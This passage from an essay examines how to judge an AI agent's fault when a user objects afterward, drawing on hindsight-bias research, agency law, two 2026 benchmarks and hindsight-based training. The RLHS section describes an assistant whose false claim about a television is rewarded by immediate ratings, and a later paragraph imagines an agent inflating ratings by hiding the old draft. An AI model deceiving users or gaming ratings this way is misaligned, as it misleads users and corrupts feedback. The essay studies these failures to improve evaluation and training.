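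Fischhoff admits that people can learn from an outcome. If someone has seen two of four similar wars end in a Gurkha victory, a third such victory is a reason to raise their estimate of how likely the Gurkhas are to win. An agent can likewise learn from a late objection that objections are more common than it thought. This is a good reason to ask more often in future, but it doesn't change what the agent knew when it acted.

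The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. One, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference between the groups, and put the effect at 0.12 when it combined all the comparisons. The summaries of the two failed attempts are worded almost identically, so they may report the same data.

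With outcome bias, by contrast, a person can know exactly how likely a bad result was and still think worse of the decision because that result occurred. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good.

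The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom saw several versions of the same case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw one version. In the case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

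| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision, with an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. But most participants thought the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have been judging whether the decision turned out well for the patient. A user who says the agent "got it wrong" may also mean that the result was bad, in which case a developer who hears an accusation of carelessness has misunderstood them.

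Courts face the same problem, because negligence depends on what a person should have done before the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked whether a city should pay for staff to tend a drawbridge in winter. One group considered the question in advance. Two other groups heard the same expert testimony, but acted as jurors after ice had destroyed the bridge. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the first group said the city should hire the staff, while 56.9% of the jurors said it should have. In one of the juror groups, a judge warned that likelihood is hard to judge after the event, but the warning made no significant difference.

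Hindsight also biases professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a study in which judges who knew about the harm were more likely to find negligence, because they thought they would have foreseen it and expected the defendant to have foreseen it as well.

Since warnings and good intentions help so little, it is better to hide the outcome from the person who judges fault. A reviewer could see the request, the files the agent had read and its plan, but not whether the user objected, and then judge whether the agent should have asked about voice. Including cases where the user was satisfied would keep the reviewer from assuming that every case had gone wrong.

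### Blame when the decision maker is an AI system

People don't always blame AI systems as these experiments suggest. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Stuart and Kneer found that people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Their explanation is that a bad outcome makes people look for someone who can more easily bear the blame, such as the system's creator. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tended to credit both the human and the AI for good outcomes but to blame only one of them for bad ones, and which one they blamed varied.

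If this applies to the proposal, the same objection could lead a user to say "the agent ruined it", "I should have checked", or "this company makes bad software". A developer would learn little from any of these about what the agent should have known.

Users may also draw overly broad conclusions. In the experiments in *The AI Double Standard*, one AI's immoral act lowered people's opinion of AIs in general. This drop was larger than the drop in their opinion of a human's group after that human acted immorally. Flattening a proposal is not really immoral, so the effect may be much weaker or absent. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) discusses hindsight bias and outcome bias in connection with how people adjust their trust in automation after each interaction.

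A more direct test would describe the same agent, request and plan to three groups of people. One group would learn that the user was pleased, another would learn that the user objected, and the third would learn nothing about the user's reaction. Any difference in how much fault the groups found with the agent would come from what they were told about the user's reaction.

### Authority and ratification in agency law

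The law has a developed answer to when a person acting as another's agent goes too far. In the United States, the standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It calls the person who delegates the work the "principal".

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act. The belief has to rest on what the principal has said or done. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would under the circumstances. A wish that the principal forms later or keeps private does not remove authority the agent already had.

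A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it afterward. The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The principal can ratify through words or conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefits of a contract, but is generally not bound if they did not know the material facts. They must accept or reject a transaction as a whole.

Under these rules, whether an agent was entitled to act depends on whether it had authority at the time, not on whether the result delights or dismays the principal. The principal can repair an unauthorized act by ratifying it, but the agent was still wrong to act.

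The standard fits an AI agent imperfectly. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the software is not legally an agent. The rules also mainly concern acts with legal consequences, such as signing a contract. Sending a proposal to the client might have such consequences, but rewriting an internal draft normally has none. The standard can therefore help us think about fault here, but it doesn't settle who would be liable.

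It is unclear whether an AI agent has beliefs that could be reasonable. A workable substitute is to ask what a competent agent with the same instructions, files and tools would have concluded. This standard can be more demanding than the one for a human assistant. An agent that has searched five years of the user's email and found six messages defending a colleague's style has information that few human assistants would remember. But it may not know something an assistant would have learned by being in a meeting, such as that the user winced when someone praised "corporate polish".

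Ratification suits documents poorly because users can accept part of an edit, but its requirement that the user know what they are approving works well. If the user forwards the proposal without noticing that the factory story is missing, they have accepted the text they saw, and the agent shouldn't record that they consented to the cut.

### Verdicts on the four origins

Whether the agent's belief was reasonable, what it should repair, and what it should learn all depend on where the user's objection to the proposal came from.

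| Origin of the objection | Was the agent at fault? | Should the result change? | What should the agent learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user had the wish but didn't state it | Only if the context made it evident | Yes | A preference about voice in documents like this one |
| The user held the value but didn't think of it | Only if the agent's information pointed to it | Yes | The value behind the objection |
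| The user mispredicted their reaction | No, if the preview was fair | Yes, if the dislike lasts | To show this user a sample before relying on a forecast |
| The user formed it from the result and its display | No, unless the display was misleading | Yes, if the user still wants it after a fair comparison | Little, until the objection recurs in another setting |

A user who thought that keeping the team's style was too obvious to mention may have been right. If nearly everyone who asks for a finished team proposal expects this, a competent agent should expect it too. If expectations vary, either the user or the agent could have prevented the problem with a short instruction or a single question. The agent then shares the fault only if asking was worthwhile given what it knew at the time.

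If the user had forgotten the value, a general question such as "anything else?" would probably not have brought it to mind, so the agent isn't at fault for not asking one. It would be at fault if it had seen the user restore colleagues' phrasing in three earlier documents and still didn't mention voice, because those edits were evidence that voice mattered to the user.

If the preview was fair and the user gave permission, the agent is not to blame when the user has mispredicted their own reaction. But that permission is no reason to leave the user with a document they dislike. Making them keep it would teach them little, since they may soon misremember what they expected.

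If the user formed an objection only after seeing the result, the agent could not have learned of it beforehand. But if similar users often object, the agent might have predicted the objection and should have weighed that chance before acting. The objection may still be a good one, so the agent should offer a finished version in the team's voice for comparison and change the document if the user prefers that version.

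Whether the agent was at fault depends on what it could see when it acted. Suppose Ines has always hated uniform prose, while Rosa dislikes it only when she sees it beside the draft. If both typed the same request and left no other evidence of their preferences, the agent had the same information about each of them. If it then made the same decision for both, it can't have been careless toward Ines and careful toward Rosa. The origin of a preference affects fault only by changing the evidence available beforehand, so a developer can judge fault without knowing whether the user held the preference all along or formed it after seeing the result.

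The agent most needs to know where an objection came from when it is learning from that objection, because if it treats Rosa like Ines, it will get its next proposal for Rosa wrong. The user's own account also helps least here.

### How benchmarks score what nobody stated

Developers judge agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. The rules must define which unstated preferences count, and two benchmarks from 2026 define them differently.

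*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. For each task, at least three curators agree on what a satisfactory result must contain, including what the user would reasonably expect but does not say. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice on preparing for the cold. The standard covers observable properties of the work and excludes the user's subjective satisfaction and unexpressed preferences.

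This resembles the reasonable person standard in agency law. If three curators agreed that a team proposal should keep the team's voice, an agent that failed to keep it would lose points. If they disagreed, the benchmark would not score voice, however much a particular user cared about it.

Even strong agents often miss users' expectations. Huang and colleagues split each task into components and counted those that fell short of full marks. Among four high-scoring configurations, 16.5 of every 100 components lost points because the agent missed an implicit need, compared with 22.3 among six low-cost ones. In one task, a user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. The agent noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't check whether local rules allowed such rentals.

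In slightly more than half of these failures in the high-scoring group, the agent had looked into the need but then left it out of the finished work or buried it. These cases are the benchmark's clearest evidence of fault by the agent, because an agent whose own notes mention the missing point can't be excused on the grounds that nobody told it.

The curators wrote their criteria before the scored runs, which protects them from hindsight about those runs. But the curators also revised the criteria after reading pilot results, so some may have arisen the same way as those dietitians added after reading AI-written answers. When three people recognize a want only after seeing a failure, it may not be one they would have expected beforehand.

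In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and follow what particular users said. They rebuilt 109 programming tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, including some from SWE-chat. As in SWE-WhatIf, a simulated user raises the original user's later requests only when the new agent's work makes them relevant. The final score covers requirements from the first message and those that came up later in the session.

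The benchmark also reports how much correcting the simulated user had to do:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction, which states that the work is wrong or incomplete, counts as 1, and a nudge, which only hints at it, counts as 0.2. New requests don't count, so one correction, two nudges and three new requests total 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. The agent isn't penalized when the user wants something new, but it loses points if the final result doesn't satisfy that want.

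This is a sensible way to treat wants that may not have existed at the start, but a user can word the same late objection as a correction or as a new request. "You've lost our voice" would probably count as a correction, and "Please bring back our voice" as a new request, although the user wants the same thing and the agent had the same chance to foresee it.

Across seven models, those that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% and needed 1.38 corrections on average, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and needed 2.17. Better models probably make fewer plain mistakes, so the figures don't show that these models anticipate users' tastes better.

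Wu and colleagues write the scoring rules for each task before looking at any new agent's solution, but they base the rules on the whole original session. The simulated user doesn't repeat every request from that session. An agent could therefore be judged with hindsight from the original session, losing points for missing something that the original user asked for but the simulated user never mentioned.

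EverydayBench is closer to testing what an agent should have known, while SWE-Together is closer to testing whether it responds well once the user speaks. An agent that ignores a text's voice until the user objects, then restores it perfectly, could do well on SWE-Together and badly on EverydayBench.

### Feedback after the consequences

There is a strong case for waiting to judge an agent's work, at least when the judgment will be used to train the agent. People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends may have to guess how well the advice will work out, and the model can influence that guess.

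Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the ratings after a simulation of what happens next. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, compares two estimates of how useful an interaction is to the user. Both use the same measure of utility:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀ to r_N measure how good each step after the conversation is for the user, given their preferences. N is the number of later steps, and γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

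- The **foresight value** is the average U that the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The **hindsight value** is the average U according to a separate model of the world, whose predictions do not depend on what the assistant told the user.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. The assistant falsely says that a set has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so training the assistant on foresight value rewards the false claim. The world model's information shows that the set lacks 8K, so the hindsight value is −1.

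Even with an imperfect world model, the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user, as long as the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead (a larger N) brings the estimate closer to the full consequences. The error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ) times the range of r. With γ = 0.9, this limit falls from 9 times the range when N = 0 to about 0.05 times when N = 50.

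In the shopping simulations, a language model played the customer and rated the assistant. One small model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' actual utility was −0.71. When trained on hindsight ratings, it averaged only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own weaker model simulated the consequences.

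The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
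| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on immediate ratings. People could hardly tell the two assistants apart, even though one led them to make far more bad purchases.

But the researchers gave these shoppers a fixed requirement, and the shoppers later learned a fact about the product. The two values also assume that preferences stay the same. Hindsight therefore corrects a false belief about the result, but it doesn't show what to do when the result, or the way the agent displays it, changes what the user wants.

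A user's reaction to a finished proposal is also a prediction, because they haven't yet presented it or heard from the client. Suppose a user rates a polished version 8 out of 10 on first reading and 4 after the client meeting, but rates a version in the team's voice 6 and then 7. An agent trained on first-reading ratings would learn to write the polished version. It could raise those ratings further by hiding the old draft, adding attractive formatting and heading the summary "Inconsistencies fixed".

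But waiting too long would bring back the incentive to wear down the user's objections. A good time to ask is soon after the consequence that matters, such as the client meeting, and before the user has lived with many similar results.

Learning from outcomes is compatible with the findings of the experiments on outcome bias. It is unfair to call an agent careless because one client's budget collapsed, but over hundreds of proposals such accidents tend to average out, and the combined results are evidence about which way of working serves users better. A judgment made after the result is known is therefore more useful for training an agent than for deciding whether it was at fault in a particular case.

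### Whether the earlier or the later self should decide

The same user approved the single voice and later objected to it, so "do what the user wants" doesn't determine which judgment the agent should follow. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein face a similar problem with nudges, changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

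In a later comment on this criterion, Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people have a clear preference beforehand and the nudge helps them satisfy it. In the second, they have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, they would be content with either of two results, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. He concludes that the criterion doesn't give a single answer in the third kind of case without further work.

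A user who forgot to mention a wish still had a clear preference. They wanted the same thing before and after seeing the result, and only the instruction was incomplete, so the agent should act on the objection.

A user's earlier instruction can outweigh a later objection if they gave it to restrain themselves. Suppose the user says on Monday, "Send it at five on Thursday, and don't let me fiddle with the style," then objects to the style at half past four on Thursday. The agent has a reason to hold them to Monday's instruction, because they expected this moment and said what to do about it. If they had only approved "a single voice," they would have given no such instruction, and the approval shouldn't bind them. Even with Monday's instruction, the agent should remind the user of what they said and let them overrule it, since they may have noticed a real problem.

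Cases are hardest when the agent's own action shapes the user's later judgment. A user who receives the uniform version may be happy with it after a month, but might have been just as happy with the mixed one, so an agent that chose either version could point to a satisfied user. The examples of Bob and Charlie showed that an agent can go wrong by always following the user's later self or by always following the earlier one.

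The user's views before and after seeing the result should settle different questions. The user can give permission only before the agent acts, so fault should depend on what the user had said by then and what the agent could infer from it. Afterward, the user has to present the document and should normally decide whether to repair it. For future proposals, the best guide is the user's judgment after seeing finished versions in both voices and allowing some time for the first reaction to fade.

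That judgment still depends on the comparison, but less on which version the agent delivered. If the user would come to be happy with either voice, their approval is no reason to prefer one, and the colleagues whose sentences the agent rewrites have a better claim to be asked.
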